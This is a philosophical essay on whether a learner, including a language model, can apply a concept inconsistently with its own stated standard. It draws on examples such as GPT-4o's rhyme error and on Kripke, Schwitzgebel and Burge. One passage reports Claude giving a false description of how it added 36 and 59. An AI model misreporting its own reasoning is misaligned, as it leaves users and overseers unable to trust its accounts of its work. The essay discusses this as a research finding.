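# Can a learner apply a concept one way and believe it should be applied another way?

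## Applying a concept and believing what counts as applying it correctly

People who have learned a concept can normally apply it by sorting examples, making new ones and repairing faulty ones. They can normally also say what a correct application would be, by defining the concept or judging a case. These abilities occur together often enough that a teacher who tests one usually assumes the other. Whether they must occur together is a philosophical question, but researchers can now also study it experimentally using language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

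In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line ABAB poem with the last word of the third line missing. That word had to rhyme with "out", which ended the first line. GPT-4o supplied "soft", but when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

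GPT-4o defined the concept correctly and judged the two words correctly, but it still produced the wrong line. Perhaps the neighbouring lines influenced the choice, since "soft" has roughly the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", but this is a guess. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may well fill the blank correctly, but the distinction between applying a concept and believing how it should be applied does not depend on that.

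### Dispositions, beliefs and slips

An *application disposition* is what a learner tends to do with a concept across cases, such as when sorting, producing or editing examples. A *belief about correct use* is what the learner takes to count as applying the concept correctly, and it shows in the learner's definitions, judgments of examples and corrections. GPT-4o's definition of ABAB and its "no" are evidence of its belief, while the word it put in the blank is evidence of its disposition. "Belief" is a working label here, and it leaves open whether a language model believes anything in the way a person does. We can see that the poem doesn't fit the definition without settling that question.

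A *misapplication* is an application that is wrong by the public standard, whatever the learner believes. "Soft" is a misapplication because English speakers do not rhyme it with "out". A *divergence* is a stable mismatch between how a learner is disposed to apply a concept and its own beliefs about correct use. Requiring the mismatch to be stable excludes a *slip*, which is a one-off failure that reflects noise or inattention. For example, if someone types "their" for "there" in a hurry and recognizes the mistake on rereading, we would not infer a standing tendency to confuse the two.

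The ABAB poem alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o made a chance error or applied the concept one way while believing it should be applied another. Language models usually draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so "soft" could be one unlucky draw, and the model might produce "about" on the next attempt. To establish a divergence, one would want to give the model the same blank many times, try other poems with the same gap, and ask the follow-up question in several wordings. Chance seems unlikely to explain the wider pattern, since the seven models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an instance of a concept they had just defined correctly. But that rate covers 32 concepts, with one response from each model for each concept, so it doesn't show how consistently a model would repeat any single failure.

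A learner may also have opinions about itself, which are easy to confuse with its beliefs about correct use. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) use one prompt to ask a model which of two sentences is grammatically correct and another to ask which it is more likely to produce. Only the answer to the first expresses a belief about correct use.

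Misdescribing how one reached an answer is different from believing that another answer is correct. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) discusses a case in which Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel, one estimating a sum of around 92 and the other working out that the last digit must be 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. That description of its process was false, but it is not evidence that Claude applies addition one way and believes it should be applied another, because the schoolbook method also gives 95.

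### Four comparisons

Reports that a model "fails to apply" a concept can rest on any of four comparisons, and people often run them together.

An application of a concept can be compared with the public standard. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, where the usual pattern is five, seven, five. They use it to show that human misunderstanding tends to be systematic, since this person will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Each poem misapplies the concept but does not diverge from the poet's own idea of a haiku. Most benchmarks only score a model's answers against a key, so they cannot show whether the answers diverge from the model's own idea of the concept.

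An application can also be compared with the learner's own definition instead of the public standard, and here "soft" conflicts with GPT-4o's account of ABAB. If GPT-4o had wrongly defined ABAB as a scheme in which neighbouring lines rhyme, and then written a flawless ABAB poem, the poem would meet the public standard but break the model's own definition. For a good practical reason, the benchmark that Mancoridis and colleagues built counts failures only where the model's definition was correct. In those cases, any application that breaks the public standard also breaks the model's definition, so the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

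The ABAB rule tells us that two lines must rhyme but not which words do, so a learner could sincerely hold the rule, think that "out" rhymes with "soft", and apply the rule consistently with its beliefs. To rule this out, we can compare the application with the learner's own verdict on it. For the poem, that verdict is the "no" about "out" and "soft". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a starker example. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 is true or false. Here the application was right and the verdict wrong, the reverse of the haiku writer's situation, so a mismatch can occur without any misapplication. Such mismatches recurred in the paper's tests, where GPT-4's answers and verdicts agreed only 76 per cent of the time.

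The last comparison is between a learner's output and what it represents internally. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network nicknamed TaxiGPT, which Vafa and colleagues trained to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and its turns so far. Nearly all the turns it produced were legal, but some implied streets that cannot exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced the taxi into detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had not come close to recovering the city's map. In later work with Freitas, Queloz and Beckmann recovered a faithful map from the numbers that the network computes as it runs. They traced the illegal turns to a later step, in which the network marked the taxi's position on the map too weakly on unfamiliar routes, so that a wrong intersection could override the right one.

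On that diagnosis, TaxiGPT's output conflicts with its internal map. This is a divergence between application and belief only if the map counts as a belief about which turns are correct, which is open to dispute. TaxiGPT produces only turns, so nobody can ask it for a definition or a judgment. When a model can answer questions, researchers can check evidence about its internal states against its answers, which makes it easier to assess whether those states are beliefs.

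### How learning from examples can produce both sides

Some learners apply a concept but have no beliefs about what counts as applying it correctly. An image classifier for X-rays learns from images paired with labels. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels, and the resulting mapping from images to labels is only an application disposition. Such a disposition may be a poor one, even if it usually gives the right label. Eshuijs and colleagues, in a study that Queloz and Beckmann cite, trained the language model GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on the actors' names, and swapping a name for one associated with the opposite verdict often flipped the label.

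A learner's disposition to apply a concept can therefore match the public standard on familiar cases and depart from it on others. A plain classifier has no output in which it could state a standard. Running it again on the same X-ray only applies the label again, without judging whether the first application was correct. Researchers can show that the classifier mislabeled an image, but it gives no definition or verdict that its sorting could conflict with. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that people infer from an X-ray classifier's score only that it will do well on similar images, not that it understands vision.

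Language models also acquire beliefs about what counts as applying a concept correctly, because of what is in their training text. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next word in a vast body of text, given the words before it. *Fine-tuning* continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as instructions paired with good replies. In *prompting*, a user supplies some text and the model continues it, with no change to its internal numbers.

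The text in question is full of both words in use and *metalanguage*, which is language about language. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of stating that "kick the bucket" is an idiom meaning "die". *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, draws on online forums where learners ask about such matters. *Speaking of Language* distinguishes metalanguage about a whole language, such as a dictionary definition, from metalanguage about one instance, such as a judgment of whether a given sentence is grammatical. This distinction matches the two ways to elicit a belief about correct use, which are asking for a definition and asking for a verdict on a particular case.

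A person can follow a pattern in language without being able to describe it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos note that five-year-olds form regular plurals of nouns they have never met, with no concept of a noun. Linguists call this tacit knowledge. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models, arguing that asking a model to label grammatical constructions tests its explicit knowledge about language and leaves its tacit knowledge largely untested. Kevin Newsom, an American judge, conflated the two in a 2024 opinion on an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He suggested that language models, having trained on so much ordinary writing, could usefully predict how ordinary people use words. Schneider and Anastasopoulos object that learning a pattern of use is different from stating it in reply to a question.

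Could training on both kinds of text bring them into line anyway? For a text of words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, pretraining reduces the sum

−log *p*(*w*₁) − log *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) − … − log *p*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁),

where each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. A sonnet contributes its terms and an encyclopaedia entry on sonnets contributes others. No term takes a poem of the model's own and checks it against the model's own definition. There is some indirect pressure towards agreement, since the same network has to predict both texts, and since textbooks often print a rule right beside its examples. That falls well short of a guarantee. Researchers who want agreement write the demand in themselves: Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just those pairs in which its answer and its verdict matched, and *Position* (2026) proposes scoring a model's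 descriptions of its own traits against its behaviour.

Writers whose text is used to train language models do not always follow their own recommendations either. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) studies the reform of gendered words, where such a mismatch is likely. Its experiment varies how strongly a prompt draws attention to word usage, for instance by asking for the "best" completion of a sentence instead of the "likely" one, and checks whether the model's word choice changes.

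Rhyme poses a further difficulty for language models because it depends on sound, and their training text consists of spellings. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) asked language models to list the rhymes in existing poems. They often missed pairs with different spellings, such as "praise" and "days", and grouped words like "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which end in the same letter but do not rhyme. The paper also remarks that language models can write rhymed verse perfectly well. If so, they are better at producing rhymes than at recognising them, the opposite of what happened with "soft". However, the scores compare the models' answers with those of human annotators. To show that a model's use of rhyme diverges from its judgments, one would have to ask it to judge rhymes it had written itself.

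A model's verdicts are also imperfect evidence of its grammatical knowledge, because asking whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether the model understands the question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that Dentella and colleagues found near-chance accuracy and a tendency to answer yes when they asked models such questions. Hu and Levy blamed the demands of the task. Another method checks which of two nearly identical sentences the model gives the higher probability, and models agree with human judgements much better by that measure. Song, Hu and Mahowald tried both methods on the same English sentence pairs and found that, after fine-tuning, models retained grammatical knowledge that they failed to express in chat.

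The same doubt applies to people. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points out that many people would do badly on questions about grammatical rules they follow every day. A wrong verdict may therefore reflect trouble with the question, and some apparent divergences will disappear once the question is easier. I doubt that the ABAB case is one of them, because "Does 'out' rhyme with 'soft'?" is about as plain as such a question can be, and GPT-4o answered it correctly.

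### Four views of the mismatch

On one view, how a learner applies a concept determines what they believe about its correct use, so a lasting mismatch between the two is only apparent. On another, the standard of correct use is independent of what the learner does, and a learner can accept it while regularly falling short. Mancoridis and colleagues take such a mismatch to show that a language model does not understand the concept, because nobody who understood it would give that combination of answers. Queloz and Beckmann attribute the mismatch to separate mechanisms within a single model, where the mechanism that produces a correct explanation of a rule need not control what the model writes when it applies the rule.

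## The view that application settles what a learner believes about correct use

*Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives the example of Smith, who answers 28 whenever someone asks him for 19 + 19, because he never carries the one. The natural description is that Smith knows what "+" means and keeps adding wrongly. But one could also say that Smith uses "+" to mean adding without carrying, and that 28 is the right answer to the question as he understands it. On that description, his use of "+" cannot diverge from his belief about its correct use, because his use settles what he takes it to mean.

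The obvious way to find out whether Smith has a separate standard is to ask him for it. Suppose he says that to add two numbers you count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. For 19 and 19 that gives 38, so his own answer seems wrong by his definition. But this follows only if he means by "count" what we mean, and we have to watch him count to find that out. If he then defines "count" for us, the same question arises about the words in that definition. The philosopher Saul Kripke describes this regress in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where a sceptic suggests that by "count" a speaker may always have meant something else, "quount". Since definitions have to stop somewhere, one might conclude that they stop at words whose meaning is fixed by how the learner uses them, and that a learner's definition means only what the learner's applications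 make it mean.

*Semantic dispositionalism*, a theory based on this thought, is the view that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways. Dispositions cover more than past behaviour. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Smith is disposed to leave out the carry even in sums nobody has set him.

The theory does not yet show that application takes priority over everything else. People also use words when they give definitions and judge examples. If Smith gets 38 with marbles and 28 on paper, he has two conflicting dispositions, and a dispositionalist who favors the answer on paper needs to give a reason. GPT-4o's "no" about "out" and "soft" raises the same difficulty. A dispositionalist could respond by counting all of a learner's dispositions and treating none of them as decisive.

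### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002) defends roughly this account of belief in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. His main example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. We associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls its *dispositional stereotype*. The cluster includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer, and to think certain things, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype closely enough, in the respects that matter in the context. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient.

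Some departures from the stereotype don't count against the belief. Joe may believe he has beer but tell a guest he has none because he is stingy, or keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel excuses these departures because Joe would behave as expected once the guest or the bomb was gone. He offers no general rule for deciding which departures to excuse, and doubts that anyone could write one.

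Unexcused departures can leave a person in between believing and not believing. Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when she is talking about a man. She would withdraw the rule if such a word came to mind, but usually none does. Schwitzgebel thinks it is fine to say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but wrong to say so if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. She is quite sure of the rule in some situations and acts against it in others, which is different from being 60 per cent confident of it. He writes that "there are no further facts to report" once we have described all these dispositions.

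A learner who defines a concept well and applies it badly has a mixed profile of the same kind. Schwitzgebel lists a similar, familiar pattern in which people can often answer "yes" when asked whether something is true, but fail to give it as the answer to an open question or to act on it unprompted. On his account, the belief is the whole pattern, including application, so there is no separate belief for application to diverge from. The mismatch is still real, and Schwitzgebel thinks we rightly find such profiles incoherent, but he denies that either the definition or the application shows what the learner really believes.

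Schwitzgebel's account is about people, and conscious experience is central to it. If a language model feels no surprise at a missing rhyme, it lacks part of the stereotype for the belief, however well its answers agree. Someone who applies the account to models must either treat them as permanently in between believing and not believing, or drop the experiential part, which Schwitzgebel uses to answer old objections to behaviourism.

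### Plus and quus

Kripke's objections apply mainly to semantic dispositionalism, which is meant to explain meaning without presupposing it. Schwitzgebel is not attempting such an explanation, and he freely mentions other beliefs when he describes a disposition.

Kripke imagines a person who has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, and 57 keeps the arithmetic easy. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "+" she has always meant *quus*, where

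*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

All her past sums fit both functions. The sceptic accepts that her memory is perfect and that 125 really is the sum of 68 and 57. He asks what made it true that she meant plus. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that she meant the other function is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about her ought to make it false.

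Her dispositions seem to be that fact. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57, she would have said 125, whereas someone who meant quus would have said 5. Kripke has three objections to this answer.

A learner's dispositions are also finite. She would die before she finished reading some very long numbers, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore move the threshold and propose a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers she could ever add and gives 5 for the rest. All her dispositions fit that function too.

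Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that could never happen. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same sort of object there as it is here, while a person who could add those enormous numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that is no evidence of her present talent. David Lewis tried to decide between adding and quadding by arguing that adding is the more natural thing to mean. Even if he is right, her dispositions alone don't settle what she means.

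On the theory that Smith means whatever function his answers follow, his answer of 28 is correct, and nobody can make the same mistake every time by their own standard. Kripke's sceptic concludes that the theory is wrong. But this argument assumes that Smith means addition even though he is disposed to answer 28. It therefore already assumes that his standard can differ from his stable practice, so it cannot prove that such divergence happens.

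A determined dispositionalist will reject the second premise and say that Smith is wrong only by other people's standard. That standard is enough for a teacher to mark his answer wrong, but the reply has the odd implication that Smith would be mistaken when he learns to carry and says "I've been doing it wrong all along", because he used to do a different operation perfectly. His readiness to take back the old answers is good evidence that he meant addition. But that readiness is also a disposition, so a dispositionalist who considers more than the answers Smith gives to sums can cite it too.

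**Normativity.** Kripke also thinks that dispositions are the wrong kind of fact. The woman's dispositions determine what she *will* answer to 68 + 57, but the fact that she means plus determines what she *should* answer, even if she is too tired to get it right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he held that almost all the other objections come down to this one. This objection is heavily disputed. Most philosophers accept that if "green" means green, it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else. Many of them, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny that this places speakers under any obligation. If they are right, a dispositional theory only has to identify the correct answers, though it must still deal with finitude and error to do so.

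### Ideal conditions and Båve's alternative

The usual reply to the error objection is that meaning depends on what someone would answer under ideal conditions, without fatigue, drink or distraction. Kripke argues that the dispositionalist can't describe these conditions in a way that saves the theory. If we describe them physically, say as extra brain matter and a much longer life, we have no idea what the person would answer, and she might go insane. If we describe them as conditions in which she carries out her intentions for "+", we have assumed that she intends to add, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

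Jared Warren's 2020 proposal is more modest. Someone means addition if she stably gives the sum in the great majority of normal situations, which are those where she is clear-headed. "Stably" means that the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions. These conditions don't mention meaning. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a person could satisfy them all and still mean some quus-like function, if she always got that function wrong by giving the sum. This is the error objection again, and Warren can deny that anyone sober and attentive could answer against her own meaning every time. That reply commits him to saying that Smith, who is perfectly sober, means something other than addition.

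Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, thinks that dispositionalists should never have defended the claim that Kripke attacked. Nobody would say that to mean *prime* one must be disposed to tell, for any number, whether it is prime, and in his view a person can likewise possess the concept of addition while being hopeless at sums. The dispositions that matter have to be easy ones. He works his theory out for the concept *and*. Put simply, a person possesses it if two things are true of her:

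- If she considered inferring "snow is white" from "snow is white and grass is green", and had no motivating reason against doing so, she would infer it at once.
- If she considered inferring the joint claim from the two separate ones, and had no motivating reason against doing so, she would infer that at once too.

The same must hold for every other pair of claims.

The conditions rule out some apparent counterexamples. A claim too long for anyone to grasp doesn't count, because nobody can consider it. A logician with an eccentric theory may refuse the inference, but she has a motivating reason, which need not be a good one. The conditions don't cover cases where a neuron fails to fire. Båve could have added "provided that her brain is not malfunctioning", but a malfunction is a departure from proper functioning. Proper functioning here would just mean making these inferences, so the theory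 would be trivial. He instead requires only that the two conditionals be true sufficiently often over a stretch of time, and accepts that concept possession is vague to the same extent.

This answers the objections from finitude and error well, but it does little to support the view that application settles what a learner believes about correct use. In a footnote, Båve suggests a similar basic inference for plus: if there are *m* of one thing and *n* of another, and nothing is both, then there are *m* + *n* things altogether. Smith may be ready to make that inference, in which case he could possess the concept of addition and still answer 28. Båve saves the theory by basing the concept on a small core of dispositions, so a learner's other applications can conflict with the concept.

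### Sampling a network's dispositions

Testing a person's dispositions one at a time tires or teaches her. Researchers can avoid both problems with a trained network, because its internal numbers stay fixed after training and they can ask it the same question a million times, starting afresh each time. If researchers have access to those numbers, they can also read off the probability that the network gives to each possible next word.

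This answers the sceptic's first version of quus, since we can ask the network for 68 + 57. It doesn't answer the version with a movable threshold, because every language model has a limit on how much text it can take in, and the threshold can be set beyond that limit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models on these grounds. It argues that use can explain why a model behaves correctly on cases close to its training data, but not why a word should keep its meaning indefinitely far beyond them. The problem is less pressing for a concept with fewer cases than addition. A list of 10,000 English words contains just under 50 million pairs, and a researcher could ask a model whether each pair rhymes.

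Blackburn's reply works a little better for networks than for people. A network can add long numbers one digit at a time, writing down each step, and giving it more room to write doesn't change its weights. But if it gets one digit in a thousand wrong, independently of the others, it will get a 1,000-digit sum right only about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-digit sum almost never. It is then disposed to give wrong answers for very long numbers, so the problem of finitude becomes a problem of error.

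Sampling helps us identify slips. If a model answers 125 in 970 of 1,000 cases and its other answers are scattered, we can call those noise without knowing what it means by "+". But if it answers 28 to 19 + 19 every time, a million more trials will not show whether it is making a mistake by its own standard. Warren's condition also fits networks badly, because a network with fixed internal numbers doesn't improve with practice. If it gets 1 per cent of sums wrong, its ratio of errors to correct answers will settle near 1 to 99 and never approach zero. And sampling doesn't answer the normativity objection, because the answers show only what the network does, however many we collect.

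Which ideal conditions could we specify for a network without begging the question? A reasonable test is whether someone who had no idea what "+" means could check that they hold. Such a person could make sure that:

- the computer has no faults;
- the question fits within the length limit;
- the program takes the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random;
- the model has a fixed amount of room for working;
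- the questions use a set of wordings chosen before anyone saw the results.

She could not check that a prompt "brings out what the model really knows", or pick the wording that yields the most correct sums. Defining "functioning properly" as giving the sum fails too. Defining it as doing what training rewarded also has a problem, because training rewards a model for predicting text, and some of that text contains bad arithmetic.

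Acceptable conditions can still give different results. A model might carry correctly when it has room for working and fail to carry when it has none. Preferring the first condition because it yields the sum begs the question again, so we would need some other reason, such as using the same condition for every concept. A more serious problem is that we can use ideal conditions to choose the circumstances in which we examine a learner's dispositions, but not to choose which dispositions to examine. If GPT-4o still supplied "soft" and denied that it rhymes with "out" under all five conditions, both would be dispositions under ideal conditions, and we would still need a way to choose between them.

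Båve's version also needs adjusting. We could say that a model "considers" an inference when the premises and conclusion are in its prompt, and that an instruction to answer wrongly gives it something like a motivating reason. "Sufficiently often" would have to apply to sampled answers instead of stretches of time. But a model might fail an easy inference because of an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, which is neither a reason nor a malfunction. Båve designed "sufficiently often" to allow for the occasional misfiring neuron, and it would have to allow for much more to cover failures like this.

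### Belief as a stored state

Representationalists object that a belief is a mental representation, stored so that it can guide inference and action, and that dispositions are effects of the belief rather than the belief itself. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, illustrate this with an old experiment on sorting playing cards. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and more accurate than people asked to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles are the same. Representationalists can explain the difference by the extra "not" in the second group's representation of the task, while dispositionalists can count the slowness as another disposition but have not explained it.

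Representationalists can also explain mixed profiles. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that inconsistent beliefs like these survive together because the mind stores them in separate fragments and uses them on different occasions. They also distinguish failing to store something from failing to access it. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, apply similar ideas to Ben, who reads an email saying that a bridge is closed, complains to his wife about it, and still drives towards the bridge the next morning. Perhaps an old belief that the route is open took over, or he failed to access the new belief and fell back on habit. Ben has two conflicting beliefs only on the first explanation, but he behaves the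 same way that morning on both.

Moore and Botterill also doubt that most beliefs have a stereotype. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on what else she believes and wants. Schwitzgebel can partly answer this, because he lets a person's other attitudes excuse a departure from the stereotype, but for many beliefs the excused departures would far outnumber the cases that fit it.

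Dispositionalists have a reply to the general objection. Imagine aliens who act and feel just as we do, but whose brains store nothing like our representations. If they offer their guests beer from the fridge and are surprised to find none there, it would be strange to deny that they believed there was some. On this reply, we talk about belief to understand how someone will act, think and feel, and the underlying mechanism matters only because it produces those patterns. Schwitzgebel allows that representations may be part of the mechanism, and presents his account as a complement to representational theories in cognitive science. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this concedes too much, because they see no reason to say that belief is anything other than representations if representations fully explain the patterns.

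The two sides partly agree about mixed cases. Moore and Botterill agree that there is often no plain answer to what a person really believes, and Schwitzgebel agrees that we can still investigate why someone's dispositions are inconsistent. If a model defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then breaks it, both sides can ask whether the rule was absent from the process that wrote the poem, or present but overridden. A representationalist expects the answer to show what the model believes, while Schwitzgebel would take it to explain how the model came to have mixed dispositions.

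## The view that the standard of correct use stands apart from application

A dispositionalist can count Smith's readiness to take back his old sums as another of his dispositions. But Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes two people who have different beliefs even though they share all their dispositions. If he is right, we could know all of a learner's dispositions and still not know which standard the learner's applications have to meet.

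### The arthritis patient

Burge's patient has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up his claim and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

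Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, history and pains, in a community whose doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. Until he speaks to his doctor, he utters the same words and has the same dispositions. But there he is using the word correctly, and it does not mean arthritis. He has no other word for arthritis either, so Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about it. The two men believe different things only because the people around them use a word differently.

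When the patient accepts his doctor's correction, he shows what philosophers call *deference*. He treats the doctor as better placed to say what counts as arthritis, which would make no sense if he thought his own use of the word settled the matter. Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, discusses Wittgenstein's imagined pupil, who can write the series 0, 2, 4, 6 in response to the order "+2" but after 1000 writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teachers tell him to look at what he is doing, he doesn't understand them. He breaks the public standard, as the patient does, but gives no sign of accepting it.

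Even so, the patient's case is not quite a divergence. Before the doctor corrected him, he would have said that the ailment in his thigh was an example of arthritis, so his verdict agreed with his application, as the haiku writer's does. His application conflicted only with the combination of a definition he didn't know and his more general belief that "arthritis" covers whatever doctors and dictionaries say it covers. He accepted a standard that some of his applications failed to meet, but he couldn't have said which ones. He would diverge in the full sense if he accepted the correction and then kept telling his wife that he had arthritis in his thigh.

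One objection is that the patient was never wrong by his own standard. He may have had his own concept that covers thighs as well as joints, so that the doctor only taught him a new use for the word. His next question, about what is wrong with his thigh, counts against this, because he would have no new reason to ask it if he had only learned a new label for a condition he already understood. Another objection is that he understood the concept well enough and made an ordinary medical error. In that case he still has the concept and misapplies it, so the objection weakens Burge's claim about social surroundings more than it weakens the separation of standard from application.

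### Having a concept without mastering it

Many philosophers treat such cases as exceptions that deference makes possible. On their view, the patient can think about arthritis because he relies on doctors who fully understand it. Greenberg (2010) argues in *Thoughts Without Masters* that people can think with concepts they only partly grasp even when they defer to nobody, and that some of these are concepts nobody fully grasps.

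His target is the *achievement view*, on which a thought involves a particular concept because the thinker is exercising a disposition to do what that concept requires, such as sorting objects or making inferences in certain ways. On a crude version, you can think about penguins only if you are disposed to apply your concept to penguins and nothing else. Someone who always took gulls for penguins would then have a concept that covers both birds, and her judgments would all be true. This is the same objection as Kripke's argument from error. Defenders can answer it by distinguishing what a person does from her underlying ability, which tiredness or distraction may mask.

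Greenberg thinks this distinction doesn't help with the arthritis patient. Let THARTHRITIS be a concept that covers degenerative conditions both in the joints and outside them. It differs from ARTHRITIS only in the cases the patient gets wrong, and his ability is exactly that of someone who has fully mastered THARTHRITIS. He has no better ability that something is masking. If his abilities determined which concept he uses, he would have to be thinking about tharthritis, but it seems odd to say that this concept figures in his thoughts at all.

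A theory that leaves room for error must also explain why the applications it picks out determine meaning. Suppose someone proposes that a mental symbol means whatever its owner would apply it to during the first full moon of the century. She could then be wrong on every other night, and the theory might even assign her the right meanings. But as Greenberg says, it would be absurd to think that her behaviour at full moon gives the symbol its meaning. Dispositionalists who appeal to ideal conditions likewise have to explain why a learner's answers in those conditions should have authority over her other answers.

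On Greenberg's own *responsibility view*, a thought involves a concept because the thinker is subject to the standard that goes with that concept. Your judgment that a table is square involves the concept SQUARE because you are subject to a standard under which judging a thing to be square is correct if it is square and incorrect otherwise. People can be subject to standards they cannot meet, so a person could misapply a concept all her life and still have it. Greenberg would still need to explain what makes someone responsible to one standard rather than another, and he accepts that without such an account his view is only a first step.

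A learner can also be responsible to a standard without believing in it. A driver abroad is subject to a speed limit she has never heard of, and breaking it doesn't conflict with her beliefs. The responsibility view therefore allows for systematic misapplication, but a learner's use diverges from her belief about correct use only if she also accepts the standard in some way, as the patient does when he defers.

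### The regress of rules

A learner who accepts a standard for using a concept must still be able to apply some concepts without consulting a belief about how to use them. Suppose she writes an ABAB poem by recalling that the first and third lines rhyme and then looking for a word that fits. To use this belief, she has to apply the concepts in it, including *first*, *line* and *rhyme*. If she applied *rhyme* by consulting a further belief, say that two words rhyme when they match from the last stressed vowel onwards, she would also have to apply *match*, *stressed* and *vowel*. If she had to consult another belief each time she applied a concept, she could never apply any.

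The earlier regress about "count" concerned what a definition means. This one concerns how anybody could use a definition, even if its meaning were settled. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, gives the example of the Fibonacci series, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which every number after the first two is the sum of the two before it:

*x*ₙ = *x*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ₋₂.

The formula lets us continue the series only if we can already recognise a sum, a pair and when one number precedes another, and we may have no further formula for recognising those. Supposing that the learner has stored the rule somewhere deeper doesn't help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke considers the idea that a competent adder has the rule engraved on her mind "as on a slate", and his sceptic replies that an engraved rule is as open to deviant interpretations as the plus sign.

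Wittgenstein responds that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation", and which shows in what we call obeying the rule or going against it. He compares this to following a signpost, which people can do because others have trained them to react to signposts and because there is a custom of using them.

The regress shows that beliefs about correct use can't guide every application. This makes it easier to see how a learner's applications could differ from her beliefs. If she applies *rhyme* without consulting her beliefs about rhyme, her applications may not match them. But this doesn't explain how an application can be right or wrong when the learner consults no rule.

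### Responses that seem fitting

Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, gives the example of a child who has learned to count by twos just by imitating other people. After 40 the child says 42. If we suggest that she should have said 43, she is puzzled and insists that 42 comes next, although she may be unable to add 2 to 40 or say what this step has in common with the previous one. Ginsborg thinks the child takes 42 to be appropriate to the numbers before it, without relying on any rule that makes it so. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*. A parrot can learn to say "green" in response to all and only green things, but it does not take its response to be appropriate.

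The child says 42 because human beings naturally respond to that sort of training by going on that way, not because she senses that 42 fits. It strikes her as right because she has this tendency. To mean addition by "+" is then to be disposed to give the sum and, in giving it, to take it as the appropriate answer. This stops the regress, because the child needs no rule to find 42 fitting. But Ginsborg has to assume that the child can think of a response as appropriate, and she accepts that she has not explained this in more basic terms. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* objects that there is no motive for preferring her account to those of Barry Stroud and John McDowell, who don't try to reduce meaning to anything more basic.

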